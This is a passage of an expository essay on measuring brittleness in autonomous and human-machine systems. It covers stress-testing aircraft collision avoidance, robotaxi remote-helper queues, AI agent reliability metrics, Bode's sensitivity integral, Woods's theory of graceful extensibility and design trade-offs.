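Importance sampling is a better way to estimate the rate. The engineer simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If large outages are 1,000 times as common in the simulation as in the city, each failure during one counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 200 such failures in 1,000 runs, the estimated rate is 200 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 5,000. The engineer still has to know how common large outages are in the city to set the weight.

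Mapping the boundary requires closely spaced runs on both sides of it. Adaptive stress testing is not designed to produce these, and it scores all failures alike, so a pass at 490 feet gets the same reward as a collision. But an engineer can start from a failure the search has found and change one thing at a time. For example, they could delay one pilot's turn by a second, then two, until the aircraft pass safely. Plotting the closest distance between the aircraft against the delay gives a performance curve for that one disturbance, which would show whether the safety margin shrinks gradually or disappears at once.

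### What a search can miss

Once the algorithm has found a failure, it searches only for a more probable one, so it can stay near the first failure and miss another kind elsewhere. The search also depends on how closeness to failure is measured. If the robotaxi company scores closeness by the length of the queue for helpers, the algorithm will find outages that overload the helpers. The score won't guide it toward a case in which dozens of cars block the only exit from a parking area, because the queue may stay short until the cars are stuck.

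Even within the region it explores, the search may not find the most probable failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars and found that an algorithm using deep reinforcement learning discovered failures that were more probable than those found by the tree search that Lee and colleagues used. Running several algorithms from many starting scenes reduces the risk of missing a failure, but finding none does not prove that a system is safe. Lee and colleagues found no failure from 82 of their 100 two-aircraft scenes, and they acknowledge that they could not tell whether failure was impossible in those scenes or the algorithm had missed it.

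Searches can also compare two designs. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side from 2,700 starting scenes and looked for cases where only one of them failed. They found 28 failures that only ACAS X had and, in a second search, 39 that only TCAS had. Random sampling also favors ACAS X, which they found reassuring. The counts are weak evidence because they depend on where the algorithm searched, but the individual cases show a trade-off. ACAS X tends to alert pilots later, which avoids many unnecessary alarms but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

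### The weakness of simulated people

The simulated pilots always obey instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. Many of the failures depend on these delays, for instance when two aircraft cross in altitude while a pilot is still reacting. Slower pilots would therefore move the boundary, but measuring how far would require repeating the search with different delays.

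The simulation could be too pessimistic in some ways and too optimistic in others. It left out the traffic alerts that real pilots receive before the first instruction, which make them less likely to turn suddenly toward another aircraft. But Lee and colleagues note that an instruction that stops and then starts again may confuse pilots or make them doubt it. A simulated pilot who always obeys cannot become confused, so the search would never find a collision with that cause. Similarly, a robotaxi simulation whose helpers always answer correctly in one minute would miss failures caused by late or wrong answers.

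Better models of people need data that are hard to collect. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says these data nearly always require several rounds of development. Researchers may begin by asking participants to think aloud, or by having a hidden person stand in for the system before a working version exists. Sparrow and colleagues want real operators, or close substitutes, to take part in experiments early in a system's design. A company with a limited budget could use a simulated search to find a few dozen suspicious cases and then give them to real helpers.

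### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking database. Testers can rerun the same task many times at little cost, which makes agents convenient for reliability research. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics and applies them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It tests the models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks involving web research and work with files, and on 26 airline customer service tasks with simulated customers from the τ-bench benchmark.

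The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p̂* of its runs at a task, its *outcome consistency* on that task is

$$C=(2\hat p-1)^2$$

Five successes in five runs score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1 because the agent is perfectly consistent. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake.

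*Robustness* is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Most of the models were robust to failing tools but less robust to reworded instructions. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, that model completed 67.7 percent of the airline tasks under normal conditions. It scored 1.00 for failing tools and 0.894 for reworded instructions, which implies that rewording lowered its accuracy to about 60.5 percent.

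Other metrics measure *predictability*, or whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and *safety*, which combines how often an agent breaks rules with how serious the violations are. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They leave out safety because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8 percent on one set of tasks and 79.5 percent on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Its overall consistency, which partly reflects whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, was 0.61 on the first set and 0.84 on the second. Its robustness was 0.95 and 0.97.

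### Did more capable models become more reliable?

The agents' reliability improved, but by much less than their accuracy. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages over airline tasks and GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents completed 16.7 percent of its tasks and had a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate completed 80 percent and scored 0.85. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

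Part of this gap comes from how the scores work. An agent that succeeds in 10 percent of its runs at every task has the same outcome consistency, 0.64, as one that succeeds in 90 percent, so a model could improve from one to the other without raising its score. The least accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.71, presumably because it failed so consistently. Robustness has little room to rise, since many of the scores are already close to 1.

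Counting only the tasks that an agent solves in every run gives no credit for consistent failure. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports this count for 18 models on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 52 percent of the tasks in all five runs.

The results on predictability are stronger evidence that reliability lags behind. Recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at telling which tasks they will get wrong. The tracker measures this second ability as the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. On GAIA, some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

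The size of these differences is uncertain because twenty-six airline tasks are a small sample. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also warns that agent rankings can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. The results don't cover models released since mid-2026.

### Which metrics could reveal a collapse

Consistency measures ordinary variability. If an agent succeeds in 97 percent of its runs and the runs are independent, it has only a 54 percent chance of succeeding twenty times in a row. That may be unacceptable to an airline, but it does not mean that the agent is close to a boundary.

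Robustness is more relevant because it involves stress, but it compares only two conditions, which is too few to reveal an abrupt fall. Suppose an agent needs twenty successful tool calls to finish a task, and tries each call up to four times. If every attempt fails independently at the same rate, its results would be:

| Attempts that fail | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 97% |
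| 30% | 85% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 6% |

A test at 20 percent, the rate Rabanser and colleagues used, would give this agent a robustness score of 0.97 and miss the collapse at higher rates. The agent could collapse at a lower rate than the table shows, because when a server is down, all four attempts fail together and the retries don't help.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) comes closer to measuring a boundary. It defines reliability as a function of how many runs in a row must succeed, how heavily the tester alters the instructions, and how often tools fail. A *critical threshold* is where reliability drops below an acceptable level. Because reliability depends on three quantities, this threshold is generally a surface rather than a single point, as it is for a fleet that faces several stresses.

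Gupta's experiments tested too few levels to map that surface. They used 20 tasks, three levels of alteration and two levels of tool failure, with models that are now old. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original instructions and 141 of 160 with the most altered ones. An airline that needed a success rate of at least 80 percent could not tell from these figures how much more alteration would push the agent below it. The scale of alteration is also partly arbitrary, because it adds up weights that the designer assigns to changes such as synonyms and irrelevant details.

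Two of the other metrics, confidence and the amount of work per task, could give early warning if testers tracked them as stress increased. An agent whose confidence drops before it starts to fail can hand the task to a person in time, while one that stays confident as it fails has the same fault as the expert systems McCarthy described. The amount of work per task may also rise before accuracy falls. On GAIA's harder tasks, Gemini and many of the Claude models took far more actions than on the easy ones. An agent that needs forty actions for a task that used to take ten may still get the right answer, but it has less spare capacity if conditions get worse.

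## Why no general measure has been agreed

Measures of brittleness cover only the stresses that somebody thought to include. Testing an AI agent with failing tools and reworded instructions, for example, shows how it copes with those problems, but the same agent may fail when an airline redesigns its booking system. Measures for hospitals and power plants have the same limitation. Researchers would therefore struggle to agree on a general measure even if they had common units and plenty of failures to study.

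### Surprises are missing from the list

Alderson and Doyle require anyone who calls a system fragile to specify which disturbances it is fragile to. A surprise is an event that the model behind a system's design or plans did not cover, so nobody can list it beforehand. Adding each surprise to the list afterwards may not help with the next one. Waymo, for example, learned about large outages from the San Francisco power cut, but the following summer more than 30 of its cars got stuck in a parking area at a fireworks show.

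One way around this is to describe stresses by their effects instead of their causes. The robotaxi company can measure what happens when requests triple, when half the helpers cannot work, or when the cars lose their phone connection, without foreseeing every parade, hailstorm or burst water main. With ten helpers, the boundary is about 61 affected cars for any event that makes each of those cars ask for help every ten minutes.

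This works when an unfamiliar cause acts in a familiar way, but not when an event acts in a new way, as the jam in the parking area did. A general reserve has a similar limit. Ten spare helpers can deal with many kinds of trouble, but they are useless if the phone network is down.

According to Woods, some companies that run large websites embrace small failures even during important periods of operation, because these failures show how well people recognize an anomaly, block a cascade and decide which functions to preserve. An observer could time and score each of those skills. A team that has handled ten different failures well will probably handle an eleventh better than a team that has handled none, but this assumes that the eleventh calls for the same skills.

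### People move the boundary

Suppose two hospitals each had 100 equipment failures last year, and one failure in each hospital harmed a patient. In the first, backup equipment dealt with 98 failures, and nurses rescued the patient in one of the other two. In the second, backup equipment dealt with only 50, and nurses rescued the patient in 49 of the other 50. The hospitals have identical safety records, but if a staff shortage halves the chance of a rescue, the first can expect 1.5 harmed patients a year and the second 25.5.

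The second hospital's managers may not see the danger, because people who have adapted well to difficult work make it look easy. Woods calls this the *fluency law*. In Woods's account, organizations also explain such rescues away by arguing that trouble is rare, that the record is improving, or that people get into difficulty because they depart from the rules. Managers then press staff to follow the plan more closely, which discourages the initiative that made the rescues possible. A brittleness score would also discourage that initiative if it counted every improvised fix as a deviation.

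The boundary can also move without anyone intending it. If the robotaxi company grows from 600 cars to 900 and keeps its ten helpers, ordinary demand rises from about five requests a minute to about seven and a half, and helpers still pick up a request within seconds on average. But they now start to fall behind when 31 cars are among dark signals, down from 61, so last year's test of the smaller fleet no longer gives the correct boundary.

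Punzo, Tewari and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering Resilient Complex Systems*, make this a general objection to testing a system in isolation at the design stage, because the system and its surroundings keep changing throughout its life and new ways to fail keep appearing. They also argue that engineers can hardly quantify the resilience of a system that has not yet lost any performance. This claim is too strong for limits that engineers can calculate from a design, but it is nearly true of the resilience that people contribute.

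Because of these problems, engineers need to date each measurement and repeat it whenever the staff, the software or the workload changes. Punzo and colleagues similarly want engineers to keep evaluating and learning between disruptions. Engineers also need to count rescues, which would distinguish the hospital with one rescue from the hospital with 49. The count depends on accurate reporting, though, and a nurse who expects a reprimand for improvising will not report it.

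### Bode's integral

A single score could be misleading even if engineers understood a system completely and it never changed, because protecting a system against some disturbances can make it more sensitive to others. The engineer Hendrik Bode proved a precise version of this tradeoff for feedback control, in which a controller measures an error and acts to reduce it.

Suppose a ship's autopilot turns the rudder in proportion to how far the ship has strayed from its course. Wind and waves swing the heading back and forth. The *sensitivity*, |*S*|, is the size of these swings with the autopilot on, divided by their size with it off. At a sensitivity of 0.1, the autopilot removes nine tenths of the swing, and at 2 it doubles the swing. The table gives the sensitivity for two settings of an invented autopilot, a gentle one and a strong one that turns the rudder four times as far for the same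 error.

| Time for one full swing | Gentle setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| about 10 minutes | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| about 1 minute | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| about 30 seconds | 1.24 | 2.24 |
| about 6 seconds | 1.01 | 1.04 |

The strong setting is much better against slow swings and much worse against 30-second ones. The ship takes time to respond, so when the rudder takes effect a quick swing has already reversed, and the rudder pushes it further. (The figures come from a loop gain of *k*/(*s*(*s* + 1)), with *k* equal to 1 or 4 and time in units of ten seconds. The loop gain is the combined response of the autopilot and the ship.)

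Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give Bode's result as

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega=0$$

where *ω* is the frequency of the disturbance. The logarithm is negative where the autopilot shrinks the swings and positive where it amplifies them. On a plot of the logarithm against frequency, the two areas are therefore equal. The control engineer Gunter Stein compared this to a conservation law for "sensitivity dirt", which a designer can move around but not remove.

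The result holds only if the system is linear (doubling the disturbance doubles the response), does not change over time, and is stable with the controller on. The loop gain must also have at least two more poles than zeros (the values of *s* at which it becomes infinite and zero, respectively), so that at high frequencies it falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency. Finally, it must have no unstable poles, which would make the ship veer off course by itself.

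If the ship does veer off by itself, the integral becomes

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_i \operatorname{Re}(p_i)$$

where the *p*ᵢ are the unstable poles and their real parts measure how quickly the ship would veer. The total is now positive, so the autopilot has to amplify more than it reduces. The balance can also shift in the designer's favor. In one of Emami-Naeini and de Roover's examples, the loop gain is (*s* + 1)/*s*², which has only one more pole than zeros, and the integral is −π/2. They show more generally that, for a system that is stable without feedback, the total depends on how much faster feedback makes it.

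Emami-Naeini and de Roover point out that a designer can rarely, in practice, spread the amplification over high frequencies thinly enough that nobody would notice it, because the controller would have to work over an enormous range of frequencies. With a limited range, the amplification is concentrated in a peak. In the invented ship, the peak rises from 1.5 at the gentle setting to 2.3 at the strong one.

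Biologists have found the same trade-off in models of living systems. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* describes a model in which stronger feedback keeps the concentration of a type of cell steadier against slow disturbances but amplifies medium-frequency ones. *Frequency Domain Properties and Fundamental Limits of Buffer-Feedback Regulation in Biochemical Systems* (2018) shows that buffering, in which a cell keeps a store that absorbs and releases a molecule, can ease the trade-off by reducing Bode's integral.

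### Why the integral is only an analogy for organizations

An organization meets almost none of Bode's conditions. An emergency department that changes how it works as its backlog of patients grows is neither linear nor constant. Nobody can place strikes, cyberattacks and power cuts on a frequency axis, so there is no frequency range to integrate over.

The integral is also a poor guide to collapse in machines that meet the conditions most of the time. A rudder, for example, can turn only so far. Once it reaches its stop, a larger error no longer produces a larger response, so the system is no longer linear and the theorem no longer applies. Bode's result therefore describes trade-offs inside the boundary but not what happens at or beyond it, which is what brittleness concerns.

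An organization can also improve in one respect without an equal loss elsewhere. Ten more helpers would make the robotaxi fleet cope better with power cuts, parades and hailstorms, and the cost would be their wages.

Real trade-offs exist, but analysts have to establish them case by case. Waymo's confirmation checks guarded against a mistake by a single car at a dark traffic signal, but exposed the whole fleet to a backlog when many signals went dark together. Punzo and colleagues describe a more severe example from Brisbane in January 2011. Persistent rain and inflow from other reservoirs filled the Wivenhoe dam past the levels at which its operators could choose whether to release water. They then had to release water to protect the dam when the surrounding waterways were already full, which helped cause a catastrophic flood.

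Alderson and Doyle regard Bode's formula as the clearest example of a hard limit on robustness, and they also cite limits from communication theory and computing. But they call these limits a poor foundation for an integrated theory because their assumptions are specific and largely unrelated. They found the attempts to unify some of the limits encouraging.

A measure therefore needs to report fragility to several disturbances, before and after any change. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* describes the engineer's view of control as managing fragility by moving it to where parts are more reliable or errors more tolerable. Unlike a single average, a report on the ship's two settings would let a captain see where the fragility went and decide whether 30-second swings matter on the planned route.

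### The theory of graceful extensibility

Woods responded to these difficulties with a theory, published in 2018, of how systems keep adapting or fail to. It assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Woods derives ten statements from these assumptions and calls them *proto-theorems* because they still need testing. They apply to anything that can adjust how it works, from one nurse to a national railway. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) lists them in three groups.

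- **Managing the risk of saturation.** Every unit has a limited capacity to adapt, and events will sooner or later exceed it. A unit therefore needs some way to extend its capacity when demands threaten to use it up.
- **Networks of units.** No unit can manage this risk alone. Its neighbors can add to its capacity or eat into it, and the pressures they put on one another change which goals each of them puts first.
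- **Outmaneuvering constraints.** Performing well far from saturation and performing well close to it take different capacities, which compete for resources. Each unit has a partial view of the world and misjudges its own capacity and that of others, so it has to keep checking.

Much of the San Francisco outage fits, including the way Waymo's overload spread to the city's 911 dispatchers.

Even an engineer who accepts all ten statements can't calculate anything from them. According to the theory, the effort needed to stay in control rises as the remaining capacity shrinks, but the theory doesn't specify the function. The queue formula supplies one for robotaxi helpers, and Eraslan and colleagues' ratio measures the reserve of an aircraft's control surfaces, but neither applies to a hospital ward. The theory also provides no common unit for adding a helper's free minute to a dispatcher's free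 phone line, and no probability for events outside the plans.

Woods gives two definitions of brittleness, one based on how rapidly performance falls and the other on the risk of saturation. Suppose one hospital fills up one day in ten and then slows down gradually, while another fills up one day in a thousand but then its performance collapses. The second hospital is more brittle by the first definition but less brittle by the other. A researcher therefore has to choose between the definitions before proposing a measure.

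### Testing the theory on a railway

Moerman and colleagues made what they call a first attempt to test the theory, using the introduction of the V250, a high-speed train for service between Amsterdam and Brussels under the name Fyra. The project lasted more than eleven years, and the manufacturer delivered five years late. Service began on December 9, 2012. Less than six weeks later, the whole fleet left service after ice had caused one train to lose a base plate and other trains had suffered repeated incidents. The existing service on the route had already ended, and there was no adequate fallback.

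The researchers used pattern matching, which means writing down what a theory predicts and then looking for it in the record. They divided the ten proto-theorems into 24 smaller patterns. One researcher went through videos, reports and internal memos and coded 430 items, and a second, focused round produced 176. Of the 24 patterns, 21 matched. For example, the theory predicts that some units will protect their own capacity at the expense of their neighbors, and the record showed that the main contractor did not disclose all the defects it had observed.

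The three mismatches are more relevant here. Nobody in the project seems to have recognized capacity for maneuver as a quantity, or treated risk as a function of how much of it remained. The record also lacked evidence for the distinction between capacity far from saturation and capacity close to it. Moerman and colleagues find the first mismatch understandable because the parameter "currently lacks measurability". They still recommend that organizations adopt capacity for maneuver as a performance indicator, which will be hard until someone works out how to measure it in a project of this kind.

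The 21 matches show that Woods's concepts can describe a real failure in some detail, but they are weak evidence that the theory is true. The researchers chose the V250 as an example of failure and knew how it ended. Several of the patterns, such as conflicting goals and too much optimism, would probably turn up in most large projects, including successful ones. Moerman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no rival theory and that no independent researcher checked the coding. The evidence is also uneven, since two of the ten proto-theorems each account for only 2 percent of the 176 items, or three or four.

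The match between theory and evidence is one of the loosest for brittleness itself. The theory's pattern concerns how rapidly performance declines, but the evidence included no figure for the rate of decline. It was that the interface between track and trains was fragile and that trial runs could not reveal every defect. A stronger study would give independent coders the records of several train introductions, some successful, with the outcomes removed, and test whether they could use the patterns to tell the failures from the successes.

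### Is graceful extensibility the opposite of brittleness?

Woods describes brittleness as the opposite of graceful extensibility, which is a system's ability to extend its capacity when events push it past its limits. But a system can decline gently without adapting. A platform on yielding rods, for example, sags gradually as the load grows, without anyone having to intervene. The rods can't extend their capacity, so the platform has no graceful extensibility, but it isn't brittle either.

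A system can also adapt well and then collapse abruptly. Suppose the robotaxi company calls in ten extra helpers during an outage. The wait then settles above three minutes only when about 220 cars are affected, up from about 75. Past that point, the share of requests that helpers answer within three minutes still falls as steeply as it did with ten helpers.

| | Abrupt fall | Gentle decline |
|---|---|---|
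| Does not adapt | platform on snapping rods | platform on yielding rods |
| Adapts | fleet that calls in helpers until it runs out | emergency department that narrows its work step by step |

Woods could answer that a system that cannot adapt fails gradually only while events stay within what it was designed for. The yielding rods, for example, give warning of a heavy load but may give none of corrosion. This is a fair point about surprise and a good reason to value people who can improvise. Woods could also return to the operational definition, which makes brittleness and the ability to adapt opposites, but then "brittleness" no longer refers to an abrupt fall. Mentges and colleagues' definition requires both a sudden collapse and a failure to adapt, so it provides no name for the two cases in the table that have only one of these.

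It seems better to treat graceful extensibility as one of several ways to reduce brittleness, and to measure the two separately. Otherwise a company could report that it had made its fleet less brittle when it had only postponed the same collapse.

### One index, several measures or a workshop

Bush and colleagues' ratio of areas is an attempt at a single index, which a regulator could write into a rule and a buyer could use to rank bids. But an index has to combine the distance to the boundary with the abruptness of the fall, and someone must decide how much of one makes up for the other. Suppose one fleet copes with 60 affected cars and then seizes up within ten minutes, while another copes with only 40 but takes an hour to seize up. A city that rarely has large outages might prefer the first, while one whose traffic police need half an hour to reach an intersection might prefer the second.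 Further testing of the fleets would not settle which weighting is right.

An index can still work for a narrow purpose. A company that compares two versions of its software using the same helpers and simulated outages has already settled most of the choices that make a general index arbitrary.

Reporting several measures separately leaves the reader to decide how to weight them. The table compares three ways to staff the invented fleet of 600 cars.

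| | Ten helpers | Five helpers, improved software | Ten helpers, ten more on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected cars at which helpers fall behind | 61 | 29 | 61, then 182 once the others arrive |
| Settled wait with 100 affected cars | 6.5 minutes | 22 minutes | about 1 minute once the others arrive |
| Driving time between requests on an ordinary day | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Helpers on duty | 10 | 5 | 10 |

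The second option is cheapest and interrupts passengers least, and the profile shows what the company gives up in return. The third depends on how long the extra helpers take to arrive, which is missing from the table. Such gaps are a typical weakness of profiles, because a company can leave out an unflattering line or advertise only the flattering ones. Regulators or buyers therefore need to decide which lines a profile must include before anyone runs a test. A profile also costs more to produce than a single score, and it may leave the options tied.

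Others rely on judgment. Lay and Branlat, in *Noticing Brittleness, Designing for Resilience*, treat noticing brittleness as a skill that people can learn. In their workshop on maintenance work, participants assess brittleness and then design strategies to increase resilience. A group of mechanics may know that only one person on the night shift can restart an old pump, or that the spare parts listed in the inventory are actually in another building. A performance curve would not show either fact until the pump failed.

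A workshop's findings depend on who attends and what they are willing to say in front of their managers. Two groups may reach different conclusions about the same plant, and neither can tell whether last year's changes halved its brittleness or reduced it only slightly. The plant's managers could partly check the groups' judgment by asking each group separately to list the plant's weak points and comparing the lists with the next year's incidents.

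Waiting for a general index does not look sensible. Woods (2025) still listed capacity for maneuver as a research direction in slides for a December 2025 seminar, now for settings where people work with AI agents. A profile is the most defensible choice for now, provided the people who do the work help choose its lines. The robotaxi company could start by asking its helpers what worries them. One might mention the parking area with a single exit, and the company could then test how many cars can enter before none can leave.

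## Using brittleness measures to design autonomous systems

If the test shows that 25 cars can enter the parking area before none can leave, the company can program its dispatch software to stop sending cars there after the twentieth. Most measurements of brittleness affect a design less directly, by helping engineers write requirements, compare designs, plan when a person should take over, and decide what to monitor once the system is in service.

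### Writing a requirement

A contract might require helpers to answer 95 percent of each month's requests within three minutes. The ten-helper fleet could meet that even in a month with a large power cut, because one bad evening contributes only 1 or 2 percent of the month's requests. A requirement aimed at brittleness has to name a level of stress and cover what happens beyond it. For example:

- With 100 cars among dark signals, helpers answer at least 90 percent of requests within three minutes.
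- Between 100 and 120 affected cars, that share falls by no more than 20 percentage points.
- In an outage of any size, a car without an answer leaves the intersection within two minutes.

The fleet with ten helpers would fail at 100 affected cars, where the wait settles at six and a half minutes. The rule about leaving the intersection is the most useful in an unexpected overload because it applies whatever the cause.

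Requirements also need to cover how people and machines work together. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) warns US military testers that mission outcomes alone do not reveal a team's vulnerabilities. It describes a rescue team in which a drone finds survivors, a ground robot pulls them from the rubble and a medic treats them. If survivors are few, the team might treat all of them promptly even though the robot misses half of the drone's messages. Testing against a requirement for how quickly the robot acts on a message would expose the fault before the team faces a larger disaster.

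Military programs often require a new system to maintain or improve its operators' situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. But according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), operational testers have no single standard way to quantify it.

### What safety rules require beyond the design limits

Existing rules tend to require a safe fallback without limiting how abruptly performance may fall. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their own lane, requires a car to ask the driver to take over when it is about to reach its limits. If the driver does not respond, the car must start bringing itself to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors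 and faults, and mentions backup plans as one way to do this. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A regulator could use either rule to demand a fallback, but not to decide which of two systems is more brittle.

A National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that government guidance on machine learning could not by itself meet the stringent needs of safety-critical systems, and called for new standards, regulations and testing methods. It also noted that the US aviation regulator usually joins the development of a safety system early, while the road safety regulator more often arrives near the end. Design changes are presumably expensive by then. The committee wanted manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use, instead of leaving investigators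 to find out after an accident.

Regulators also differ in how much they rely on people. When machine learning tools read medical images, a physician commonly remains responsible for the patient's safety, whereas many safety-critical fields expect a system to comply with regulations without human intervention. Neither approach suits a joint system very well. The nurse experiment showed that a wrong prediction can mislead the person who is supposed to catch it, and a rule that ignores people gives a company no reason to preserve their ability to rescue the system.

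### Choosing between designs A and B

Designs A and B, introduced earlier, score 20 and 74 in hard cases. If *p* is the probability that a case is hard, their average scores are 98 − 78*p* and 92 − 18*p*. These are equal at *p* = 0.1, so a buyer who looks only at averages should choose A when *p* is below 0.1.

Now suppose that any score below 50 is an accident. A has an accident in every hard case, and B has none. If each accident does extra harm worth *K* points, the designs tie when

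$$98-78p-Kp=92-18p\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{6}{60+K}$$

When *K* is 540, A is the better choice only if fewer than 1 case in 100 is hard. When *K* is 5,940, that threshold drops to 1 in 1,000.

The buyer could instead set a ceiling of one accident per 1,000 cases, which avoids putting a price on an accident. A meets the ceiling only if *p* is 0.1 percent or less. To show that with 95 percent confidence, the buyer would need about 3,000 randomly chosen cases, none of them hard.

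B looks perfectly safe only because its score of 74 is an average. If its scores in hard cases are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 points, about 2.3 percent of them fall below 50. B then meets the ceiling if no more than about 4.4 percent of cases are hard. The buyer therefore needs to see the spread of scores in hard cases, which neither the overall average nor the pair of averages shows.

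### Three ways to relieve the helpers

At 10.5 requests a minute, the ten helpers have a load of 105 percent and fall steadily behind. The company is considering three changes. It could put two more helpers on duty. It could let cars share answers, so that once a helper has looked at a dark intersection, other cars there use the same answer for the next few minutes. Or it could let a car that has waited two minutes pull over and withdraw its request.

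About six of the 10.5 requests a minute come from cars at dark signals. The table assumes that sharing eliminates 3.5 of them, that a helper costs $40 an hour, and that a car that has pulled over does not send another request. The waits come from the queue formula used earlier, adapted for cars that stop waiting for help.

| | Two more helpers | Shared answers | Pulling over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers' load | 88% | 70% | 98% |
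| Mean wait for cars that get an answer | 23 seconds | 4 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Cost | $700,000 a year | developing and testing the software | about 42 abandoned trips an hour |
| New failure | helpers give neighboring cars conflicting instructions | one wrong answer misdirects many cars | parked cars fill the curb |

Two more helpers raise the boundary from about 61 affected cars to 85, but the fleet still collapses just as abruptly beyond it. More helpers working on the same jam are also more likely to send two cars into the same gap.

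When machines share an answer, mistakes are rarer but each one affects more machines. Suppose a helper is wrong once in 1,000 answers and 20 cars cross an intersection. If each car gets an independent answer, the chance that at least one is wrong is 2 percent, and the chance that all are wrong is practically zero. If the cars share one answer, the chance that all 20 make the same mistake is 0.1 percent. The expected number of wrong crossings is the same in both cases, so a company that tracked only this number would miss the difference.

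Pulling over is cheap if overloads are rare. If each abandoned trip costs $30, an hour at this level costs about $1,275, and two more helpers would pay for themselves only if the fleet spent about 550 hours a year at this level. This calculation excludes harm to people other than passengers. In a three-hour outage, nearly 130 cars would pull over, and some might block bus stops or fire hydrants.

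The options differ more at 15 requests a minute. With twelve helpers, the backlog grows by three requests every minute. If sharing still eliminates a third of requests, it leaves ten a minute, which is all that ten helpers can answer. If cars can pull over, about five a minute do, and the others still get an answer within about two minutes. Of the three changes, only pulling over makes the collapse less abrupt, so the company should probably have it as a fallback whatever else it does. With shared answers as well, only about one car every 14 hours would have to pull over at the original 10.5 requests a minute.

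### Comparing designs before anyone builds them

Designers of a new system usually lack the data that the fleet's engineers have on how often cars request help and how long an answer takes, so they have to model the work. An early example, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009), presented a way to predict how changes to a team or its equipment would affect one operator's work with several vehicles.

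IJtsma and Hargis (2026) present a newer tool, the Joint Strategy Analysis Toolkit (JSAT), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*. The designer draws a network that links functions, such as planning a path, to the resources they use or produce, such as a map of obstacles. The network also includes functions and resources specific to coordination, such as the operator's monitoring of the robot and the awareness it produces.

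IJtsma and Hargis modeled a remote operator and a ground robot crossing a debris field, using a map from a simulation of earthquake damage at a nuclear power plant. The robot drives, but either partner could be assigned to plan the path, locate obstacles or work out the robot's position. They compared the possible divisions of work by their *modularity*, which is high when most links in the network lie within one partner's share of the work. High modularity should reduce the need to coordinate.

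Two divisions of work tied for the best score, 0.082. In one, the operator located the obstacles and the robot; in the other, the operator also planned the path. The worst division scored −0.163, with the operator planning the path while the robot located the obstacles and itself. Every new plan in that arrangement depends on information that has to pass between the operator and the robot, though the arrangement might appeal to a designer because it leaves judgment to the person and measurement to the machine.

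IJtsma and Hargis then simulated the crossing. Whenever the robot reached a waypoint, the simulation checked the age of its planned path and called for a new one if the path was too old. They tried each of 15 age limits, from 0 to 70 seconds, with each of nine distances the pair could see and plan ahead, from 2.5 to 20 meters. (One plotted run has a limit of 100 seconds, outside the range they give.) For each of the 135 combinations, they counted the exchanges between operator and robot and checked whether the robot entered unsafe ground. The farther the pair could look ahead, the fewer exchanges they needed to stay safe.

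A simpler calculation shows how this could make the pair brittle. Suppose the robot moves at 0.2 meters a second and needs a new plan each time it has covered the distance it could see. It needs 1.2 plans a minute with 10 meters of visibility, 2.4 if dust cuts visibility to 5 meters, and 4.8 at 2.5 meters. An operator who can manage three plans a minute reaches that limit at 4 meters. Each meter of visibility lost just above 4 meters adds far more work than one lost at 10 meters.

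The simulated operator and robot act instantly and never make mistakes. IJtsma and Hargis argue that a strategy that is difficult even under these conditions will certainly be difficult in reality. That is reasonable, but a strategy that works in the simulation may overwhelm a real operator. Each run records only whether the robot entered unsafe ground, so the results show where a boundary lies but not how abruptly performance falls beyond it. IJtsma and Hargis do not intend the toolkit for verifying a finished system, and they still want controlled studies of whether it helps designers make better decisions.

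### When to hand over to a person

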